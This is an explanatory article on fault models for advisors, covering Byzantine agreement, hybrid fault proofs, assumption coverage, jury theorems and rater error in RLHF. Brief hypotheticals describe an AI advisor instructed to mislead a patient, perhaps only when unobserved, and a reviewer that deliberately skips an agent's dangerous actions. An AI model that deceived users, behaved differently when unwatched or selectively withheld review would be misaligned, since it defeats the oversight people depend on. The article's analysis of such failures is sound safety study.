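# Fault models for human and AI advisors, from random noise to adversarial corruption

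## What a fault model says about an advisor

A fault model is a statement of how the parts of a system may misbehave. Engineers first wrote fault models for computers that have to keep working while some of their components fail, such as flight-control computers. Fault models also apply to advice, because a person or program that relies on someone else's answers is relying on a component that sometimes fails. Nobody can say how much reliance is safe without assuming something about how that component fails.

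An advisor is a person or AI system whose answers, ratings or recommendations a decision-maker relies on. The decision-maker can be a person, a learning algorithm or an AI agent. A fault model for advisors is a set of assumptions about which misbehaviours are possible, how many advisors or answers they affect, and how they are related. An advisor that is not faulty under the model is called sound, but it may still make ordinary errors if the model allows for them.

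### Three settings

Some errors can't be undone, so an agent that learns by trying every action will eventually make one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent (the decision-maker) ask a mentor (the advisor) before acting. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Roughly, the agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has asked about before. Under the paper's assumptions, the average gap per step between the mentor's reward and the agent's shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks.

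A second setting is the training of chatbots. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the usual assumption that each pair of responses has one stable probability that the first beats the second, and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. The standard formula for that probability is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The raters are the advisors, and the algorithm that fits the scores is the decision-maker.

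Some people ask several AI systems and compare the replies. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked crowdworkers to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisors, and answered again. Each advisor was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. Small panels improved people's accuracy over a single advisor, but larger ones did not improve it further. When the panel largely agreed, people relied on it too much.

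### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and an error can disappear before it causes a failure.

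A rater's belief that longer answers are more accurate is a fault. It stays dormant while the rater compares answers of equal length, and becomes active when a long wrong answer appears beside a short right one. The active fault produces an error, the rater's mistaken judgement of that pair, which leads to a failure when the rater clicks on the wrong answer. One system's failure is an external fault for the next system. The click enters the training data, the reward model's parameters shift towards length (an error), and the reward model scores a padded answer above a correct one (a failure). Those scores are in turn an external fault for the chatbot in training.

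An external fault enters a system through a vulnerability, which here might be collecting only one rating per pair. With three ratings, two raters without the bias would outvote a biased third, and the chain would stop.

A fault model for advisors describes what an advisor reports, such as a click, and leaves out the belief behind it, because the decision-maker receives only the report. Who counts as faulty therefore depends partly on how the model assigns faults. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, study how redundant flight-control computers can agree on a sensor reading. If a wire delivers corrupted data to a working processor, which passes it on unchanged, their analysis can count the processor as faulty. Ratings can go wrong in the same way. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug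 in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and people found it only months after release, by manual inspection. The original ratings may have been sound, but for a reward model trained on the buggy scores, the advisors still count as faulty.

### Guarantees are conditional

Results about relying on advice have the form "if at most f advisors fail in these ways, then the decision-maker does at least this well". For example, Lincoln and Rushby's theorem guarantees that the nonfaulty processors agree if the total number of processors exceeds a weighted count of the faulty ones, with harder kinds of fault given more weight. When this condition does not hold, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees agreement.

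A conclusion about an advisor holds only if the advisor fits the fault model, and this condition is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) first analyses a learner that observes an expert's results, then points out that the analysis implicitly assumed an expert who always acts optimally. If the expert instead mixes in results chosen to mislead, then beyond a threshold that depends on the problem, the learner's losses grow in proportion to time and it ends up "confidently wrong".

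Plaut and colleagues' mentor guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, who may be suboptimal, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be about as reckless. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the same comparison for a narrower goal, avoiding disaster nearly as well as the mentor does. This approach still includes a fault model, in which the mentor answers whenever the agent asks, keeps to one policy, and gives advice that transfers, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation must work almost as well in a very similar one. Plaut and colleagues compare their result with one that Kosoy proved in 2019. Kosoy's mentor may also be suboptimal, but takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. With that stricter assumption and a finite number of situations, the agent's reward approaches the optimum, which may be well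 above the mentor's reward.

So the more we assume about advisors' faults, the more faults we can tolerate with the same number of advisors, as long as the assumptions are true. Lincoln and Rushby describe this trade-off for computers. A detailed fault model lets designers get the most out of a given number of components, but a kind of fault they overlooked can bring the system down. Designers who assume nothing about faulty components avoid that risk, but they have to treat every fault as the worst case, so they need a lot of redundancy to tolerate a few faults. With advice, redundancy means paying for more raters per comparison or more second opinions.

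### Why an error rate is not enough

People often sum up an advisor in one number, the share of answers that are wrong. This leaves out most of what a guarantee needs. Take three advisors like Tsuchiya and Baba's, each wrong on 15 of 50 cases, and a decision-maker who follows the majority. That makes 45 wrong answers to distribute:

| Where the wrong answers fall | Cases the majority gets right |
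| --- | --- |
| Never two on the same case | 50 of 50 |
| All three advisors wrong on the same 15 cases | 35 of 50 |
| Two advisors wrong at a time, as often as possible | 28 of 50 |

Every advisor has a 30% error rate in every row. In the last row, the decision-maker would do better to pick one advisor and ignore the other two.

Wu found something similar in the training of reward models. Wu took a public set of human comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs, choosing the pairs with the clearest winner in one version and the closest calls in another. Swapping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. In the smaller of the two models Wu trained, preferences flipped on 23% of pairs after the clear pairs were swapped and on 40% after the close ones were. Swapping half of all labels at random,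 which removes the information altogether, gave 44%. Wu attributes the difference to close calls driving a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns.

The size of an error matters as well as where it occurs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses raters' grades of how strongly they prefer one response over another, and corrupts the same percentage of them in each of two ways. The first moves a grade one step up or down, so a strong preference stays fairly strong. The second replaces it with a random grade, which can turn a strong preference for one response into a strong preference for the other.

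### Four questions that tell fault models apart

Faults differ in how easily the decision-maker can detect them. A missing answer or one that fails a format check is itself a warning, but a wrong answer in the correct format is not, and AI systems produce many of those. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), which presents a method for language models that consult other models, notes that an advisor outside its competence may still give a fluent and confident answer. Detection also depends on what the decision-maker can check, and feedback can expose a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants, some always right and some always wrong. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate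 one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

A fault model should specify whether an advisor's errors depend on the question. A rater who likes long answers will misjudge the same sort of pair every time, so showing that rater the pair again will not help. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reproduce at will, from elusive ones, which they cannot. Rerunning a program is a decent remedy for an elusive fault but useless against a solid one. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) criticises some earlier models of machine-learned predictions because they treat bad predictions as merely random and so cannot represent structured errors such as mislabelling.

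Faults can be linked across advisors. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause "related", and describe building redundant components to separate designs as a remedy. Three copies of one AI model share a design, so by that standard they hardly count as three advisors. Human raters' faults can also have a common cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, and they propose a way to test this but have not measured the effect. Their argument about averaging holds even if that hypothesis is wrong. If such shifts are independent and centre on the stable preference, they average out with more labels. Adding labels does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, and correlation between raters further reduces the value of each extra label.

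The last question is whether the faults are placed to do harm. Errors can occur regardless of the harm they do, or exactly where they do the most, and some models combine the two. Dallot and colleagues consider an algorithm that must answer a series of requests and receives a suggested answer with each. Independently for each request, the suggestion comes from a helpful guide with probability 1 − β, and an adversary replaces it with probability β. Both the guide and the adversary know the whole series in advance.

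That fault model settles all four questions. Nothing marks the bad suggestions as bad. Their probability does not depend on the request, though their content does. The coin tosses are independent, which Dallot and colleagues list as a limitation. The adversary chooses the content of the bad suggestions to do harm but cannot choose when they occur.

### Behaviour and motive

The adversary in these proofs describes the worst case and, despite the name, doesn't have to be someone with bad intentions. A guarantee that holds for the most damaging bad suggestions also holds for those that come from a bug.

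Lincoln and Rushby renamed the classes in Thambidurai and Park's classification of faults because they found "the anthropomorphism in terms such as 'malicious faults' unhelpful". Nonmalicious, symmetric malicious and asymmetric malicious faults became manifest, symmetric and arbitrary faults. The original definitions did not refer to intent. A "malicious" fault was one that yields a wrong value which the receiver cannot recognise as bad.

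Byzantine failures, in which a faulty component may behave in any way, can happen without an attack. The Paper Trail's *Barbara Liskov's Turing Award, and Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2009) describes such a failure at Amazon, where one flipped bit corrupted a message that servers were passing around and the S3 storage service went down for hours. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov list software bugs, operator mistakes and malicious attacks as causes of such faults.

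An honest mistake and a lie can therefore be the same fault. Suppose that two AI advisors each tell a patient that two drugs are safe to combine when they are not, one because its training data is outdated and the other because the manufacturer told it to. The patient reads the same sentence and takes the same pills in both cases. People find the two hard to tell apart even when they know that something is wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group received feedback and had an assistant that was told to argue for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, they gave an average rating of 5.7 for how likely it was that the assistant's errors were accidental and 5.9 for how likely it was that it had been told to mislead them.

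Motive helps to predict where an advisor will err next, but the four questions capture this without anyone having to settle what the advisor intended. The advisor with old data will be wrong about drugs on which the evidence has changed, while the one with instructions will be wrong wherever the manufacturer has something to sell, perhaps only when nobody is checking. There is also a case for including motive when classifying causes. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults as malicious or nonmalicious, and they split the nonmalicious human ones into accidents and incompetence because a complete taxonomy should not obscure incompetence as a cause. Honesty, meaning whether an advisor reports what it believes, is a separate matter.

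### The main models

- Crash fault: the advisor stops answering for good, having behaved correctly until then.
- Omission fault: the advisor fails to give some answers but gives others.
- Random error: the chance of an error, given the true answer, does not depend on the question or on what the advisor is judging, and errors are independent of one another.
- Systematic error: the error depends on features of the question or of what the advisor is judging, and recurs when those features recur.
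- Adversarial corruption: errors fall wherever they do the most harm, within a stated limit on their number.
- Arbitrary (Byzantine) fault: the advisor may do anything, including telling different listeners different things.

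## Missing, detectably bad and contradictory advice

Distributed computing is the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. Researchers in this field classify faults by what reaches the receiver: nothing, something late, something wrong, or different things for different receivers. A decision-maker can sort bad advice in the same way. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993), in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, arrange the classes from narrowest to widest. These are the main ones, each with an example from advice:

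| Class | What a faulty computer does | An example from advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Halts for good | A mentor leaves and never answers again |
| Omission | Fails to carry out some tasks | A rater skips some items |
| Timing | Finishes too early or too late | A second opinion arrives after the operation |
| Incorrect computation | Returns a wrong result, the same one to everybody | A rater marks the worse response as the better one |
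| Arbitrary (Byzantine) | Anything at all | A consultant tells the surgeon to operate and the anaesthetist to wait |

Each class contains the ones above it. A mentor who leaves for good omits every later answer, so a crash is an extreme omission. An answer that never comes has missed its deadline, so an omission is also a timing fault. Barborak and colleagues treat a late result as one way of computing incorrectly, and an advisor who may do anything may also fail in any of these ways. Random and systematic errors both belong under incorrect computation, because this classification doesn't separate errors that will recur from those that won't.

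A method that copes with a wide class of faults therefore copes with every narrower class within it, but it needs more resources. In *Atomic Broadcast*, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1985) designed a family of protocols for sending the same messages to many computers, from a very simple one that tolerates only omissions to a complex one that tolerates any fault. They found that each added type of fault made a protocol more complex and increased the resources needed to run it.

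### Silence

Barborak and colleagues also list a class narrower than crashes, the fail-stop fault, in which a processor stops and alerts the others. A mentor who resigns in writing is an example. If the mentor just stops replying, the agent that asked doesn't know whether to keep waiting. Van Steen (2009) notes in *Distributed Systems* that a client likewise cannot tell a crashed server from a slow one. In practice, the agent can set a deadline and treat any answer that has not arrived by then as missing, though this sometimes means rejecting a good answer that was on its way.

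Silence is also harder to prove than a wrong answer. A listener can show others a signed wrong answer, but Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out in *The Fault Detection Problem* that no such self-contained proof exists for an omission, since the missing message may still arrive. A listener can be certain of an omission only if there is a known limit on how long messages take.

They also work out how many messages it takes to expose a faulty member of a group. Suppose ten computers monitor one another, up to six may be faulty, and the working ones must agree on which to accuse. In the worst case, exposing computers that send wrong messages takes 8 messages for every message in the original exchange. If computers may also withhold messages, it takes 81.

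Even when an answer is plainly bad, the listener may not know who is at fault. In an example from Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and reports the total to a fourth. If the total is 23, at least one of the first three is faulty, but the fourth computer cannot determine which. A decision-maker who receives only the combined score of two raters has the same problem.

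An advisor can be silent by choice as well as by accident. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 actions, five of them dangerous. A reviewer gives correct verdicts on 95 of the 100 and skips the other five. If the reviewer skips at random, a dangerous action goes unreviewed about once in every four batches. If the reviewer deliberately skips the dangerous actions, all five go unreviewed. The omission rate is 5% in both cases. In the second case the verdicts contain no warnings, just as they would if the batch had no dangerous actions.

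Checking that the reviewer is still at work doesn't help, because someone who withholds five verdicts has delivered the other 95 on time.

It is safe to treat a missing review as benign only when the decision-maker's default for unreviewed actions is harmless. If those actions go ahead, a reviewer can let any of them through by staying silent. If they wait for review, silence only causes delay, although a reviewer who wants delay can still exploit this.

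### How many advisors one listener needs

Suppose a decision-maker asks several advisors the same question, at most f of them are faulty, and sound advisors are always right. (The calculation is different if sound advisors sometimes err.) If faulty advisors can only fall silent, f + 1 advisors are enough, because at least one is sound and will answer, and the decision-maker can follow any answer that arrives. With only f advisors, all of them might be silent.

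If up to f advisors can give wrong answers, the decision-maker needs 2f + 1 advisors and should follow the majority, because at least f + 1 of them will be right and at most f wrong. With 2f advisors, half might say yes and half no, and the decision-maker couldn't tell which half was faulty. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, gives these counts for copies of a computer service.

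Suppose that, of n advisors, b are silent and s are wrong. The remaining n − b − s are right, and they outnumber the wrong ones if n > 2s + b. Each silent advisor therefore raises the number of advisors needed by one, and each wrong advisor raises it by two, because a sound advisor must be added to cancel out the wrong answer. An answer that the decision-maker can recognise as bad, such as a grade of 11 out of 10, does no more harm than silence, because the decision-maker can discard it.

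These guarantees hold regardless of which actions the faults affect, so they cover deliberate as well as accidental silence. Estimates based on average fault rates don't hold so generally. If two reviewers each skip 5% of actions independently, both skip the same action only 0.25% of the time. But if both skip whatever is dangerous, and 5% of actions are dangerous, then 5% of actions get no review from either.

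Majority voting also needs sound advisors to give matching answers. That is easy with yes-or-no questions, but two good essays on the same topic will never match word for word.

The bound "at most f" also treats all groups of f advisors alike. Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring object in *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models* that such bounds implicitly assume independent failures. If one of several identical servers is vulnerable to an attack, they all are. Faults can also spread in only one direction. When clients run code from a server they trust, an intruder who takes over the server can take over the clients, but one who takes over a client cannot take over the server this way. Advisors who look up a colleague's answer before giving their own have the same one-way dependence on that colleague.

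Warns and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to list the groups of advisors that may fail together. For example, suppose two of four advisors are copies of one AI model, and either both copies or any single advisor may be wrong. If the copies say yes and the other two say no, a head count gives a tie. But the two who say no aren't a group on the list, so they can't both be wrong, and the answer is no. This works whenever no two groups on the list together include all the advisors. The 2f + 1 count is the special case in which the list contains every group of up to f advisors.

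### Several listeners and the Byzantine generals

Sometimes several listeners have to act alike, as the surgeon and the anaesthetist do. If they trust each other, they can compare notes, see that the consultant has contradicted himself, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as waiting when in doubt. This is harder when one of the listeners may also be faulty, because each listener's account of what the consultant said is also advice that may be false.

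*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) turned this into a story about an army. A commanding general orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can send messages to one another. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

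With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee this. The first lieutenant might be in either of two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully passes on what he heard.

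The first lieutenant receives the same two messages whether the traitor is the commander or the other lieutenant. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, and since he can't tell the two situations apart, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever his colleague reports. So when the commander is the traitor and sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

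Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to a rigorous proof elsewhere.

Coping with f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If some procedure let 3f generals do it, three generals could each play the parts of f of them and so cope with a single traitor, which is impossible. The 3f + 1 count includes the listeners, whereas f + 1 and 2f + 1 count only the advisors. The same number of generals is necessary even if loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

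Four generals can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. He counts a missing order as "retreat", and retreats if there is no majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, at least two of the three orders each loyal lieutenant ends up with are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice. With more traitors, the generals need further rounds, in which they relay what others said they had heard.

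Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. Suppose nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and anyone can check a signature. A treacherous lieutenant then can't claim that a loyal commander ordered a retreat, because he has no signed order to show. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that he is a traitor, and follow a rule they agreed on in advance. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages let the generals cope with any number of traitors.

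Signatures only establish who said what. A traitorous commander can still sign a disastrous order and send it to every lieutenant, and all the loyal ones will obey it. To guard against that, the army needs to get the order from several independent sources, which again requires 2f + 1 of them.

Protection against contradictory advice may still be needed when the advice is public, because people can read the same message differently. Barborak and colleagues remark that private links between pairs of computers give a faulty one the chance to be inconsistent, but Lamport and colleagues describe how a shared wire can fail too. Without anyone lying, a faulty device may send a single signal so weak that some processors read it as a 0 and others as a 1. An advisor who writes to a whole team that a plan is "reasonably safe" can cause the same fault if half the team reads this as permission and the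 other half as a warning.

### The hybrid model and its flawed proof

Treating every fault as arbitrary is expensive. With five or six processors, the classical bound still promises to survive only one fault, just as with four. Thambidurai and Park wanted to get more out of the extra processors, so they counted three kinds of fault separately. A benign fault produces nothing, or something that every sound receiver can recognise as bad. A symmetric fault gives all receivers the same wrong value, and an asymmetric fault may give them different ones. For a asymmetric, s symmetric and b benign faults, they claimed that their algorithm works if

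n > 2a + 2s + b + m,

where n is the total number of processors and m is the number of rounds of relaying, which must be at least a. As with a single listener, a wrong value costs two places and a missing one costs one. The m is there because each round of relaying leaves out one more processor, the one whose message the others are passing on. With asymmetric faults only, and m equal to a, the condition becomes n > 3a, the classical bound.

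The classes depend on what each receiver gets. If a processor crashes halfway through sending, some receivers have a good value and others have nothing. Lincoln and Rushby note that this processor must be classed as asymmetric, although everything it sent was correct. Similarly, an advisor who answers one colleague and forgets another is in the same class as one who tells them contradictory things.

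In Thambidurai and Park's algorithm, a processor that receives no value, or a recognisably bad one, records E, for error, and passes E on to the others. Each processor discards all the E values before taking a majority vote. The algorithm was published with a proof, but Lincoln and Rushby found a mistake in it when they tried to verify the algorithm with a mechanical proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

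The algorithm can fail with five processors when the sender has a benign fault and one of the four receivers has an asymmetric fault. With one round of relaying, the condition holds in this case, since 5 > 2 + 0 + 1 + 1.

1. The sender transmits nothing usable, so the three sound receivers each record E.
2. Each sound receiver tells the others E.
3. The faulty receiver makes up a different value for each sound receiver.
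4. Each sound receiver now has three E values and one invented value. It throws away the E values, and the invented value wins the vote unopposed.

The three sound receivers end with three different values. More receivers would not help, because they would also report E and the others would discard those reports too. The published proof followed the classical one closely and overlooked the case where a sound processor passes on an E.

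The algorithm used the same symbol for a processor that is silent and for one that truthfully reports someone else's silence. People who collect advice can make the same mistake. Suppose three colleagues say the consultant never replied and a fourth claims to have the consultant's approval. If a secretary files the first three reports under "no answer", the fourth is the only one counted, and the approval appears unanimous.

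Fixing this was harder than it looked. Lincoln and Rushby first tried a separate value, RE, for a reported error. A receiver that got nothing usable from the sender would record E, leave it out of its vote, and pass on RE. A faulty sender can defeat this scheme by sending nothing usable to one sound receiver, RE to a second and an ordinary value to a third. The first receiver then sees a tie between RE and the ordinary value, while the other two see a majority for RE. Lincoln and Rushby wrote convincing but wrong proofs that their failed repairs worked, much as Lamport and colleagues had warned.

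The version that works distinguishes an error from a report of an error. A processor that receives E passes on R(E), meaning "I report an error", and a processor that receives R(E) passes on R(R(E)). The vote excludes only a plain E from another receiver. In the five-processor example, each sound receiver has three copies of R(E) and one invented value, so R(E) wins. Each receiver then removes one R, leaving E, which correctly indicates that the sender failed. The proof checker accepted this algorithm under Thambidurai and Park's condition.

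With six processors and one round of relaying, it can tolerate one asymmetric fault plus either one symmetric fault or two benign ones. Without asymmetric faults, it can tolerate two symmetric faults, or one symmetric and two benign. If all the faults are benign, it can tolerate five.

Protecting a system against contradictory messages can make it more vulnerable to milder faults. Lincoln and Rushby give the example of four processors, two of which have symmetric faults. If the sender is working, the other working processor gets the right value by accepting what the sender tells it. But if it first asks the two faulty processors what they heard, they can outvote the sender.

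### Assumption coverage

How much should a designer assume about faults? Schneider advises that life-critical systems should tolerate Byzantine failures, but considers fail-stop faults a sufficient assumption for most applications. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, offers a way to calculate which choice is better, based on a paper he published in 1992. He calls the probability that an assumption holds in the real system its coverage. Roughly,

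P(correct service) ≈ P(correct service, given the assumption) × P(the assumption holds).

Powell adds a small term for cases in which the assumption is false but the system works anyway. Apart from those cases, a system is no more likely to work than the assumption behind its proof is to be true.

Powell applies this to computers with a mean life of 5 years on a 10-hour mission. He compares two units that are assumed to fail only by crashing (f + 1, with f = 1) with four units built to survive one arbitrary fault (3f + 1). He graphs the comparison, and a short calculation shows where the curves cross.

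1. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the chance that a given unit fails during the mission is about x = 10/43,800, or 0.000228.
2. Let p be the share of failures that are crashes. The pair fails if both units fail, which has probability x², or if either one fails in some other way than by crashing, which adds about 2(1 − p)x.
3. The group of four fails if any two units fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6x².
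4. The designs are equally reliable when 2(1 − p)x + x² = 6x², which gives 1 − p = 2.5x, or about 0.00057.

So the pair is more reliable than the group of four once more than about 99.94% of failures are crashes. In failures per ten million missions:

| Share of failures that are crashes | Two units that assume crashes | Four units that assume nothing about the kind of fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
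| 100% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 99.99% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 46 | 3.1 |

A single unit would fail about 2,280 times in ten million missions. If fewer than half of all failures are crashes, the pair fails more often than that. Adding a third unit to survive two crashes helps only if more than about 99.98% of failures are crashes. Below that, the added risk of another kind of failure outweighs the benefit.

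Powell concludes that a more permissive model has higher coverage but does not necessarily make the system more dependable. The four-unit design assumes nothing about how a unit fails, but it still assumes that at most one unit fails, which is more likely to be false with four units than with two. If the designers have good reason to believe that nearly all failures are crashes, they are better off with the two-unit design.

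Designers can also make the narrower assumption more accurate. Powell describes GUARDS, a computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, which can be built with four units if faults may be arbitrary, three if the units authenticate their messages, or two if each unit checks itself and shuts down when it finds an error. An advisor who double-checks each answer and withholds any that fails likewise turns wrong answers into missing ones.

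The calculation assumes that units fail independently. If some flaw disabled all four units at once, even at a thousandth of a single unit's failure rate, it would add 2.3 failures per ten million missions to the 3.1 in the table. Copies of one AI model probably share far more than a thousandth of their failures.

Advisors also fail much more often than flight computers. A single listener can either accept whatever two advisors say or take a vote among three. If any wrong answer from the pair counts as a failure, as in Powell's calculation, the pair does better only when the share of failures that are wrong answers, rather than silence, is smaller than x, the overall failure rate. An advisor who fails on 10% of questions would have to be silent on more than 9% and wrong on fewer than 1%. A cautious specialist who refers every doubtful case to someone else might come close, but an AI system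 that answers fluently outside its competence does not, so its user is better off with three advisors who vote.

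## Random error and systematic error

The counts f + 1 and 2f + 1 assume that sound advisors are always right. But even careful advisors make mistakes, and whether asking again helps depends on the kind of mistake.

A rater whose mouse slips on one click in fifty makes random errors, which are unrelated to the question or to one another. If the same rater also mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, they make systematic errors, which recur whenever a wrong answer sounds confident.

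JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. The total error is the sum of the two. IUPAC's term *systematic examination error* extends the idea to answers that are categories. In its example, the correct answer is B, but one round of tests also gives some Cs, Ds and Es, and a second round gives Cs and Es again but no Ds. The Cs and Es count as systematic error because they recur.

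### One rater, nine answers

Suppose a rater is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and a decision-maker asks every question nine times and follows the majority. If the errors are random, the majority is wrong only when at least five of the nine answers are wrong. The chance of that is

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9 − k) ≈ 0.0196,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. So about 2% of the final answers are wrong. If the question alone determines whether the rater errs, all nine answers are the same, and 20% of the final answers are wrong.

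There are also cases in between, and some in which asking again does harm:

| How often the rater errs (20% overall) | Wrong after nine answers | Wrong as the number of answers grows without limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the time on every question | 2.0% | 0% |
| 40% of the time on half the questions, never on the rest | 13.3% | 0% |
| Always on a fifth of the questions, never on the rest | 20% | 20% |
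| 80% of the time on a quarter of the questions, never on the rest | 24.5% | 25% |

Asking a rater the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer pushes the error rate on that question towards 0% if it starts below 50%, and towards 100% if it starts above. This removes occasional mistakes but makes the rater's usual mistakes more consistent.

People's errors are partly random and partly systematic. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had 113 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged the same 80 pairs three times in one session, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". First-round answers were right 81.8% of the time. Averaging one person's three answers raised accuracy to 84.0%, and averaging three different people's answers raised it to 88.5%. For comparison, the majority of three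 independent votes, each right 81.8% of the time, would be right 91% of the time.

Their figures also show that asking the same person again helped so little because people often repeated their errors. Participants got 81.8% of the pairs right in the first round, 81.0% in the second and 71.2% in both, so they got 8.4% wrong both times. Someone who misjudged a pair in the first round had a 46% chance of misjudging it again. If the errors had been random, the chance would have been about 19%.

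Three people did better than one person asked three times because people differ somewhat in which pairs they misjudge. An error can be systematic for one advisor and still be independent of other advisors' errors. In that case, asking the same advisor again doesn't help, but asking another one does.

People might make new errors on a second guess if they had time to forget their first. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people to answer general-knowledge questions twice by guessing. Averaging a person's two guesses helped, and it helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. But when Carragher and Hancock repeated their own experiment with about a week between rounds, they found no clear extra benefit.

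Training can further reduce the benefit of averaging one person's repeated estimates. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, briefly showed people 50 to 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. After twelve practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate. Averaging one person's estimates no longer helped, because those estimates hardly varied, but averaging across people still did.

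### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem is about choices between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives it two premises:

- Competence: each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
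- Independence: whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are.

If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. As the group grows, the share of correct answers settles near p, which is above one half, so most answers are correct.

For nine advisors who are each right 60% of the time, the probability of a correct majority is

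Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k) ≈ 0.733.

Nine mediocre advisors together are therefore right about 73% of the time. Raising that figure much further takes many more advisors, especially if they are weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority vote needs at least 17 members to exceed 80% accuracy if each member is right 60% of the time, 71 if each is right 55% of the time, and 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time.

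If p is below one half, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding advisors makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine advisors who are each right 49% of the time have a correct majority 47.5% of the time, which is only slightly worse than one advisor. With 9,999 of them, the majority is right only about 2.3% of the time, whereas it would be right 97.7% of the time if each advisor were right 51% of the time. The decision-maker may not know which case applies, because it takes roughly 10,000 test questions to tell an advisor who is right 51% of the time from one who is right 49% of the time.

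The premise also requires everyone to be equally competent. Suppose one advisor is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the decision-maker should ignore the two weaker advisors. In very large groups, the members' average accuracy only needs to exceed one half by some fixed margin. The majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the group grows, but it may not rise with every added member.

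### Advisors who share a source of error

Independence fails more often than people expect. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes have common causes, such as a shared witness, method of reasoning or hot courtroom. If one juror believes a lying witness, the others probably do too.

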